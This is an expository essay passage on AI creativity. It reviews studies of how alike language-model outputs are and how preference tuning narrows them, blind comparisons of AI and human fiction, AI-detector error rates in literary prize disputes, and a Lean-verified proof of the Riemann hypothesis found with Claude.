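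Sameness is a bigger problem when people want one outstanding idea and can discard the rest. A hundred near-copies give a company little more choice than one idea, so most of the benefit of generating many and keeping the best is lost. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared GPT-4's and students' ideas for products that students could buy for under $50. When the ideas were ranked by how willing customers were to buy the product, GPT-4's were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top 10%. Having AI rewrite the human ideas made no meaningful difference to their ratings, so more persuasive wording doesn't explain the gap. But GPT-4's ideas were slightly less novel and much more alike. More recent models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's.

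Pooling many experiments shows a smaller loss of variety than the toy study did. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss when people worked with AI. The loss was larger in tasks that tightly restricted the subject of an answer, which is consistent with the toy study's brick-and-fan task. An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated a much larger loss, 0.86 standard deviations. It combined only six results, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.33, so the newer estimate deserves more weight.

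The same two researchers, Biskjaer and de Rooij, also compared the quality of ideas from people and from AI working separately. *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation* pooled 115 results from 17 studies and found a small advantage for AI that could be due to chance. The models included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude. The judges didn't know whether a person or AI had produced each idea, according to Dolan's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* (2025).

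AI ideas don't always make people's ideas more alike. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports an experiment with more than 800 people in which seeing many AI-generated ideas increased the variety of the group's ideas but didn't change how creative individual ideas were. A suggestion can broaden a group's thinking if the members wouldn't have thought of it themselves, but it can also narrow their thinking if they all adopt it.

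### Similar answers from different companies' models

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared people's answers to standard creativity tasks with those of different models, including Gemini, GPT and Llama. The models' answers resembled one another far more than people's answers did, according to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*. Users may therefore not avoid the sameness by switching to another company's product.

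*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests based on what real chatbot users had typed. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

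The 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for randomly paired answers is a poor baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because those pairs mostly answer different requests. Any two texts about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a description of a phone case. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, obtained answers from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original experiments. Some convergence remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

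Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated part of the study with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than those in the original. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the problem persisted in these newer models. All 15 models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable.

Counting ideas avoids the difficulties with embeddings. Of 750 metaphors about time from the 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river, so two picked at random would both do so about 65% of the time. The next most common comparison was to a sculptor, at 18.4%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so it is an unusually strong example for the claim that models all give the same answer.

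People, too, have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study measured how often people would choose that metaphor if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they had paid people for.

### How raters' taste narrows a model

Preference tuning can reduce variety even if the raters make no mistakes. It raises the probability of answers that score well, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Let $p(y)$ be the original probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, the tuned model gives the answer a probability

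$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally likely at first, and raters score one of them 0.5 points higher on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, the higher-rated joke becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other, so a slight preference nearly eliminates a joke that many people would have enjoyed.

A single reward also hides disagreement among raters. A joke that half of them love and half hate can earn the same average score as one that everybody finds passable. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments per item and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well where tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

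Raters also favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer text that an untuned model finds more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will learn it too.

The formula shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the reward is the answer's real merit, $q(y)$, plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \ln p(y)$. Then

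$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If the answers are equally good, the last factor makes no difference, and tuning raises each original probability to a power. This has the same effect on whole answers that lowering the temperature has on individual tokens. The following table uses invented starting probabilities for four equally good metaphors.

| Metaphor for time | Before tuning | $\alpha/\beta = 1$ | $\alpha/\beta = 2$ |
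|---|---:|---:|---:|
| River | 50% | 72% | 86% |
| Thief | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| Weaver | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| Candle | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Chance that two users get the same one | 35% | 56% | 76% |

Comparisons of models at different stages of training support this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that models tuned with human preferences gave less varied output than models that had only learned to imitate example answers. This is better evidence about the cause than most of the studies above, which compare finished products that differ in both pretraining data and tuning. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also reduce variety. After such training, Chen and colleagues' mathematical models no longer found some solutions they had occasionally found before.

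Training a model to imitate examples has a less consistent effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can leave output either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

### Ways to restore variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' experiment, increasing GPT-4's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 raised its scores on the word test and reduced repetition. It also increased the range of meaning in film synopses and very short stories, but not in haiku.

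Raising the temperature works poorly on longer texts because it affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. Suppose tuning has left a model with a 99% chance of starting a river metaphor and a 1% chance of starting another. A temperature of 2 raises the 1% chance only to about 9%, but it also raises a 0.01% chance of a nonsensical token to about 1%, or roughly three such tokens in a passage of 300 tokens. This is probably why Wenger and Kenett soon got gibberish.

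A method called min-p sampling is meant to prevent this by excluding tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. When Jiang and colleagues used it with a temperature of 2, fewer answers were nearly identical, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's own developers never showed that it increases variety, so its failure is little evidence about other remedies.

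Changing the request can help more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But they also raised the proportion of unclassifiable answers from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so some of the added variety may just be obscurity. The effective number of different ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. The rewordings take almost no effort to use, though some tripled the typical length of the answers.

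*Verbalized sampling* asks a model for several answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The most likely single joke may always be the same, but a typical list of five contains five different jokes. The method requires no retraining, but the model has to write about five times as much text for each answer used, which matters much more for a novel than for a joke. The probabilities it writes down also may not match those it uses to choose tokens.

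Terwiesch and colleagues found several ways to make AI's product ideas almost as varied as people's. They pooled ideas from different companies' models, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave the model randomly chosen personas or design constraints. Having people identify unmet needs and AI propose the solutions worked particularly well. Asking for more ideas also helped. As the number of ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, they covered more of the range of possible products, and nearly as much as people's ideas did. AI still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored.

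All of these methods leave the model unchanged, but developers can also change the training so that users get variety without asking for it. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several approaches. DivPO selects training examples to keep good but rare answers, Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid outputs, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning could bring a model's variety closer to that of the target texts, whether the model started with too little or too much. Only people who can train the model can use these methods, and rewarding novelty could make its output strange instead of inventive.

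### A habit of training or a limit of the architecture

Most of this evidence suggests that outputs resemble each other because of how developers train models and how people use them. Preference tuning changes a network's parameters but not its architecture, so the architecture can't explain why the network's output differs after tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes makes output too varied, which wouldn't happen if next-word prediction forced every model towards sameness. And when a new prompt brings out different metaphors from a finished model, the model could already produce them.

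The usual comparison with people also puts models at a disadvantage unrelated to their architecture. Fifty people bring different memories to a question, while fifty fresh conversations with one model all start from the same parameters and prompt, with no record of the other 49 answers. A closer human equivalent would be asking one person the same question 50 times and erasing their memory after each answer. Random personas give the model some of the differences in background that a crowd already has, which may be why they work.

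Wenger and Kenett's finding is harder to explain this way, because their models came from different companies and had different parameters. But those companies train on overlapping collections of text and tune their models for similar tastes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data, or training on text generated by other models, may be responsible, but developers publish too little about their training to confirm either. The diminishing returns from size don't settle what causes the resemblance, since the largest models usually go through preference tuning too.

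Researchers have yet to show that a model can match the variety of a large group of people without losing quality. Terwiesch and colleagues came close to matching that variety, but their task was to come up with inexpensive products for students, where a usable idea fits in a short paragraph. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure the quality of their more varied metaphors.

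## How readers and experts judge AI work when they do not know its source

Counting different ideas can't show whether any of them is well written. Readers have to judge that, and if they know a machine wrote the text, they may judge the machine instead of the writing. Researchers therefore use blind comparisons, in which readers don't know who or what produced each text.

### What critics dislike in AI prose

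The novelist Lincoln Michel (2026) writes in *Of Course It’s Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art* that AI art is "mostly bad now". Vauhini Vara, a Pulitzer finalist in fiction, complained in 2023 that ChatGPT's voice was "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", and said that great fiction is none of these. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) adds clichés, purple prose, poor sentence structure and needless exposition to the list of faults.

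They also asked creative writers to compare pairs of short passages and explain their choices, and the explanations give a better idea of what such complaints mean. In two passages imitating the French author Annie Ernaux, a working-class narrator and her father eat in an expensive restaurant. In one version, she says outright that they both felt uncomfortable and that her class was written all over her face. In the other, she watches a richer girl eat and says, "In those days, I didn't know what yogurt was." Two judges separately preferred the second version because it lets readers notice the class difference themselves.

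Judges also wanted specific detail. In another pair, one passage listed "police brutality, discrimination, violence", while the other described "some thirteen-year-old kid being shot by some cop". The list is accurate, but it could appear in any essay on the subject.

A third pair of passages imitated the American novelist Marilynne Robinson, and one judge chose between them on rhythm. The judge thought the first, by a trained writer, had trouble finding its rhythm, and praised the second, by a language model, for a run of parallel clauses that starts "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking".

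### The fifty-author experiment

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes in full the experiment that the Robinson passages come from. The researchers preregistered it, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so they couldn't quietly change the question to suit the results.

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the American professional degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The brief for imitating Ottessa Moshfegh, for example,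 asked for 250 words in which the narrator buys a television and video recorder on September 11, 2001, and later finds solace in replaying footage of the attacks. For each author, three writers produced one passage each, for a total of 150 human passages.

Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same briefs. They had no extra training, so their passages show what a user could get from a long, careful prompt.

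For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. They bought each author's complete works as ebooks and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt, and the researchers trained the copy to turn each description back into the author's words. They kept the passages that the briefs summarized out of the training data and checked that the new text didn't repeat the originals. Each fine-tuned model supplied one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human passages for that author.

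The judges were the same 28 writers, who never saw their own work in a pair, and 516 college-educated readers from the United States and Britain. At least 22 people compared each pair and chose the passage that was better written overall. In separate trials, judges also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. Altogether they made 10,920 choices.

### Reading the odds ratios

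Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the odds of choosing it are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds of choosing the human passage are $(1-p)/p$. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything above 1 favours the AI. The odds ratio is the square of the ratio of AI votes to human votes, so it makes a lead look larger than it is. An odds ratio of 1.87, for example, means that readers chose the AI about 137 times for every 100 times they chose the human, or 58% of the time, rather than nearly twice as often.

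The table gives both forms. The study reports the percentages for fine-tuned AI, and the formula gives those for prompted AI.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
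| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The trained writers clearly rejected the prompted AI's prose but narrowly preferred the fine-tuned AI's. The 95% confidence interval for that preference is an odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02, or about 52% to 63% of choices. It allows for differences between readers but not for there being only 30 fine-tuned passages. The result for style is much firmer. General readers already preferred the prompted AI's prose and liked the fine-tuned version even more.

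Chakrabarty and Dhillon report larger leads from the same experiment because they count majority verdicts instead of single votes. This usually exaggerates a lead, just as a party with 55% of the vote can win far more than 55% of the seats. By their count, the trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs with prompted AI and the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs with fine-tuned AI. They also use a smaller group of general readers, with 131 people.

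The trained writers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did about the quality of the fine-tuned passages. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.67 among the trained writers and 0.12 among the general readers. Two trained writers would therefore choose the same passage about 84% of the time, and two general readers only about 60%. Developers training a model to write better fiction would get a much more consistent signal from trained writers.

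Low agreement also affects how to interpret another result in the study. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned AI's passage for quality more than half the time. But 21 of the 24 people who judged each pair were general readers, and the other three were experts. The result therefore mostly shows how widely general readers' preference holds across authors, and is much weaker evidence about the experts' narrower preference.

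### What fine-tuning removed

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human-written ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

Among the prompted passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more obviously machine-made. Clichés explained about 16% of this link, and all three stylistic features that the researchers measured together explained about 25%, so most of what put the writers off must have been something else. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of the link, but nearly every passage had a low detector score, so there was little left to explain. General readers did not mind detectable prose even before fine-tuning.

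GPT-4o provides the cleanest comparison because the researchers tested it both prompted and fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that the trained writers preferred the prompted version in 12% of its comparisons and the fine-tuned version about five times as often. Both versions predicted one token at a time, so next-word prediction can't explain why the prompted version's prose was so weak.

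This supports the view that the familiar chatbot voice comes from how developers train their products. At least for short passages, it also counts against Cropley's claim that language models can never write at a professional level. It is not decisive, because Cropley scores originality as well as effectiveness, and the judges chose the better-written passage rather than the more original one.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with the $25,000 that writers in the study would earn for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only the raw text, and somebody would still have to plan and edit the book. Imitations weren't noticeably better for authors with more published work, so a very large body of writing isn't essential.

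### How the judges explained their choices

General readers mostly rewarded prose that "flows well" or is easy to follow. One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for long sentences, so the complaint may be a sign that the imitation was good. General readers often called a passage moving or beautiful without pointing to what made it so.

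The trained writers' explanations were longer, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often cited particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, a character's motives and whether an image served the theme. They also tended to notice the same things. In a pair imitating Cheryl Strayed, for example, two of them separately pointed to the same description of an enamel-blue pot.

A few weeks later, the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers for about an hour each and revealed which passages were AI-generated. Before the interviews, each writer had received 15 pairs in which the AI had won. In ten, another judge had preferred the AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred it to a colleague's. Because the AI had won every pair, the interviews show how writers felt about losing to it but can't be used to estimate how often they lost.

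Several were distressed. One said she had trusted her ability to spot AI writing and was "pretty horrified". Another had often heard that AI relies on cliché and was surprised to find "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny", but added that the excerpts weren't a novel. A third saw little difference between AI's homogenizing effect and that of American writing programmes. Others decided that the value of writing lay in the process, or in having something new to say, rather than in polished sentences.

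One writer worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique" passage. This is a serious concern with short blind tests, since readers may need to reread a strange passage, or read the rest of the book, to appreciate it. But ease can't fully explain the trained writers' choices, because they rejected the prompted AI's prose nearly three times out of four, even though it was easy enough to read for general readers to prefer it.

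### What a short imitation leaves out

The brief given to both sides described the characters and listed the events in order, based on a passage by an acclaimed author. The experiment therefore tested skill in choosing the words for a scene, but not skill in thinking of the scene.

The researchers also left the acclaimed authors' original passages out of the quality comparisons because judges might recognize them or find them online. Fine-tuned GPT-4o narrowly beat talented writers at imitating Robinson, but this doesn't show that it writes better than Robinson. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA-trained writers may not be especially good mimics. People who have spent years developing their own voices might have done better writing in them.

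The writers and the model also had different preparation. The brief contained 20 excerpts, whereas fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompt. Some of the writers had surely read the authors' books, since they could choose whom to imitate, but few people know anyone's complete works that thoroughly. This difference matters more for judging whether the model is more talented than the writers than for judging how good its output can be, since a publisher or a reader could use the fine-tuned model in the same way.

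The experiment's largest gap is that it didn't test long works. A 100,000-word novel contains about 220 passages of 450 words, and every one of them could be excellent while the plot contradicted itself or never developed. The researchers wrote that models couldn't yet keep a long work coherent without human help, but thought it only a matter of time before they could. Their experiment supports neither claim. It also can't show how well the models of late 2026 write, with or without fine-tuning.

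### Blind tests of whole stories

Complete short stories avoid some of these problems because the writer has to supply a plot and an ending. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published the most widely reported study of this kind in the journal Judgment and Decision Making in 2026. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) puts the number of participants at 1,682. They rated stories from a set of six for quality and for how engaging they were, and the researchers sometimes told them truthfully who had written a story and sometimes didn't, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

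An earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, reports that participants rated the AI-generated story as better and more absorbing than the human one. They also rated any story higher if they believed a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that AI stories falsely labeled as human-written received the highest ratings.

In two further experiments in the earlier version, 905 people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. The Star reports that only four in ten participants correctly identified the chatbot's stories. That is consistent with chance if people answered "human" 60% of the time whatever the source, since they would then recognize 40% of the AI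 stories and 60% of the human ones, for an average of 50%.

Weisberg suggested that readers liked the AI stories because they were clearer and more direct. The AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. Trained writers in the fifty-author experiment marked passages down for this kind of explanation. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, because general readers tend to like the plainness of ordinary chatbot prose, which trained writers tend to see as a fault.

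Six stories are too few to represent human and AI fiction in general. One weak human story or one unusually good AI story could decide the result. Recruiting more readers makes it more certain which of the six stories people prefer, but it can't show whether another six would give the same result.

Other tests also used only a few texts. In 2025 the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, some by published authors and some by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and rated the AI stories higher on average. Lawrence, who said he hated that AI could do this, withheld the human authors' individual scores to avoid embarrassing those who had scored below the AI (Lawrence, 2025). Without those scores, it is harder to tell whether one or two stories produced the difference.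 Michael Farrell's *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which twenty people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, so any verdict on human writing would depend entirely on that one story.

The test with the most readers was a New York Times quiz in March 2026. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people compared AI passages with human ones, and 54% preferred the AI passages. These readers chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical, and 54% is close to an even split. But if AI prose were obviously mediocre to ordinary readers, they should have preferred the human passages by a wide margin.

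AI work can also be hard to tell from human work without being good. The Star mentions Chinese research in which people struggled, even after training, to tell real voices from AI copies. But a copied voice can fool listeners even when the speech it reads is dull. For the same reason, studies in which readers guess a story's origin are weaker evidence about craft than studies in which they choose the better story.

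### Detector scores and disputed prizes

Literary prizes seem to offer a tougher test, because experienced judges read whole works and have no reason to expect AI writing. If an AI-written story won, judges would have chosen it over hundreds of rivals without knowing its source. In 2026, disputes over suspected AI use arose around the Commonwealth, Harper's Bazaar UK and Caine prizes, but the accusers relied on detector scores, and some of the accused denied using AI.

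A detector score is weak evidence against an individual author. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages in the fifty-author experiment, which is an excellent record. But a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human writing would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 150 passages without a mistake:

$$0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$$

Running such a detector on 5,000 honest entries would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The risk of false accusations is greatest when accusers scan many stories and publicize only the high scores. Prize entries also differ from the passages in the experiment, and the error rate may not be the same for writers from other countries or for other styles.

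Detectors also miss AI prose. Both programs nearly always failed to flag passages from fine-tuned models, which were the ones trained writers liked best. The stories that attract accusations are therefore likely to be those with an obvious chatbot voice. Better AI writing, if anyone has entered it, would go unnoticed, so a count of scandals can't show how often AI writing succeeds.

A denial doesn't settle much either, because honest and dishonest authors would both deny using AI. Even if an author confessed, we still wouldn't know how much of the story the model wrote. If the author asked for 50 drafts, kept one and rewrote half its sentences, the story shows what a person and a model can do together but is little evidence of what the model can do alone. So the disputes don't establish that AI can write prize-winning fiction, though they suggest that readers who think they recognize AI prose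 can disagree with expert judges about the same story.

Competitions that allow AI give entrants less reason to hide how they worked. Examples include Japan's Hoshi award, for science fiction and other short stories, and a 2024 competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which accepted human, AI and hybrid work. Sowon Park, the head judge at Santa Barbara, describes that competition in *Creative Writing and AI* (2026). A win in such a contest is better evidence than an accusation, but the entrant would still have to keep the prompts, the rejected drafts and a record of any changes to show what a model can do by itself.

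### Whether blind reading is a fair test of art

Michel objects to the idea that people should judge art blind. He points out that readers think less of a memoir when they learn that its author made it up, and that viewers are less impressed by a photorealistic painting when it turns out to be a photograph. Someone who enjoyed a dish may reasonably change their mind after learning that the menu misdescribed the ingredients. Michel values art as human achievement, expression and connection, and doesn't want to spend his limited time on a program's output, however good it becomes.

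Like Chiang's point about *Guernica*, this is a good reason not to read AI novels, but not a reason to expect them to be badly written. Michel says that AI art will probably get "better" and that its quality is largely irrelevant to how he feels. The claim that AI output is bound to be mediocre is about quality, so readers have to test it by judging the text itself, which is hard when they know its source.

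Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and his colleagues ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and found that people enjoyed the same text less when they believed AI had been involved, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but Berg says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing reliably reduced this effect.

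Haverals and Martin (2025) found a similar bias using *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many styles. They compared his versions with GPT-4's under true labels, false labels and no labels. Both the 556 people and the 13 AI models that judged the versions favoured those labelled as human. Michel could defend the people's preference as a reasonable wish for human connection. That defence is weaker for the models, which probably learned the preference from human writing or human raters. Developers who use models to judge creative writing should therefore hide the source from them too.

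Michel's strongest example concerns originality. Imagine two equally good novels about a band of fantasy races overthrowing a dark lord, one written before Tolkien and one imitating him. A reader can't tell from the words alone which author had the idea first. This is a weakness of blind tests with general readers, who may admire a passage without noticing that it is derivative. Tests can address it by using judges who know the field, or by giving judges the earlier work for comparison, while still not telling them whether a person or a machine wrote the text. None of the tests described above had experts judge originality in this way, so they are much better evidence about the quality of AI's sentences than about the originality of its ideas.

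Michel also argues that readers mostly don't want to pay $15 to $30 for a book that its named author didn't write, and that this is why people who use AI hide it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested part of this by giving 654 people a short story labelled as either human or AI-generated and asking how much money and work they would give up to finish it. Participants rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, but they would give up just as much to read the ending. Wanting to know how a story ends is different from buying a novel, so Michel may still be right about book sales. But the result suggests that people's stated opinions of AI writing are a poor guide to whether they will keep reading it.

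## AI proofs of open problems, and how far they carry beyond mathematics

Open problems in mathematics test originality better than blind readings of fiction do. If experts have tried for generations to prove a statement, a valid proof must contain something they all missed, and a proof checker can confirm its validity regardless of what anyone thinks of its author. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

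### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number $x$ about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) compares the primes with a lottery in which each number $x$ has an independent chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the real count of primes up to $n$ differs from the lottery's expected count by no more than ordinary statistical error, roughly $\sqrt{n}$.

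Of the first trillion whole numbers, 37,607,912,018 are prime. The lottery's estimate is too high by about 38,000, well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is a million here. But counting can't rule out larger errors among larger numbers, so mathematicians wanted a proof.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

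The sum covers all whole numbers and the product covers only the primes, so the function links the primes to the whole numbers. The formulas work when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and a standard method extends the function to other complex numbers. Each of its "non-trivial" zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's size is about $n^{\beta}$ for a zero with real part $\beta$. The hypothesis is that all these zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which would keep the error near $n^{1/2}$, or $\sqrt{n}$.

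Six weeks earlier, in October, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. Ignoring smaller factors, the weaker result allows an error of about $10^{21}$ in estimating this count, or 5% of the total. The full hypothesis allows an error of only about $10^{12}$, or one prime in 18 billion.

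### What Alpöge contributed and what Claude did

Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic who had studied the zeta function with Claude before. According to Anthropic, he and his colleague Ralph Furman examined a partial result that Claude had found, in August, to work out how it related to earlier research. The timeline in his November letter runs from OpenAI's release on October 6 to November 16.

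*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the letter. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two very different ideas in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and then guided them to the right full-scale version. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His example involves a method by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who used it on a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Suppose we want to show that at most $N$ points have some property. We construct a polynomial of degree $D$ that has a zero at each of those points, and make each zero count $M$ times over. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so

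$$N \times M \le D$$

A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 100 distinct zeros if each one counts ten times. Mathematicians check repeated zeros by differentiating. For example, $(x-2)^3$ is zero at $x = 2$, and so are its first two derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over directly to the original hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude hoped to get the effect of a repeated zero by chaining together many theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or 1,000 lifts when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments.

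Alpöge's employer sells Claude, so he has a reason to be generous about Claude's contribution. He also has the usual reasons to emphasize his own. He credits Claude with decisive ideas as well as routine calculation, but says he supplied the starting point, without which Claude might have had nothing to extend.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released no paper, only a proof written for the checker Lean. It had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Their checks followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,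 checked in Lean*:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Alpöge used one that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted. Human researchers had described their work on it a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent programs compared them and found that it does.
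4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several other checkers, in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

The last question matters because, as Aaronson notes, past bugs in Lean have allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved assumption hidden in its files. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

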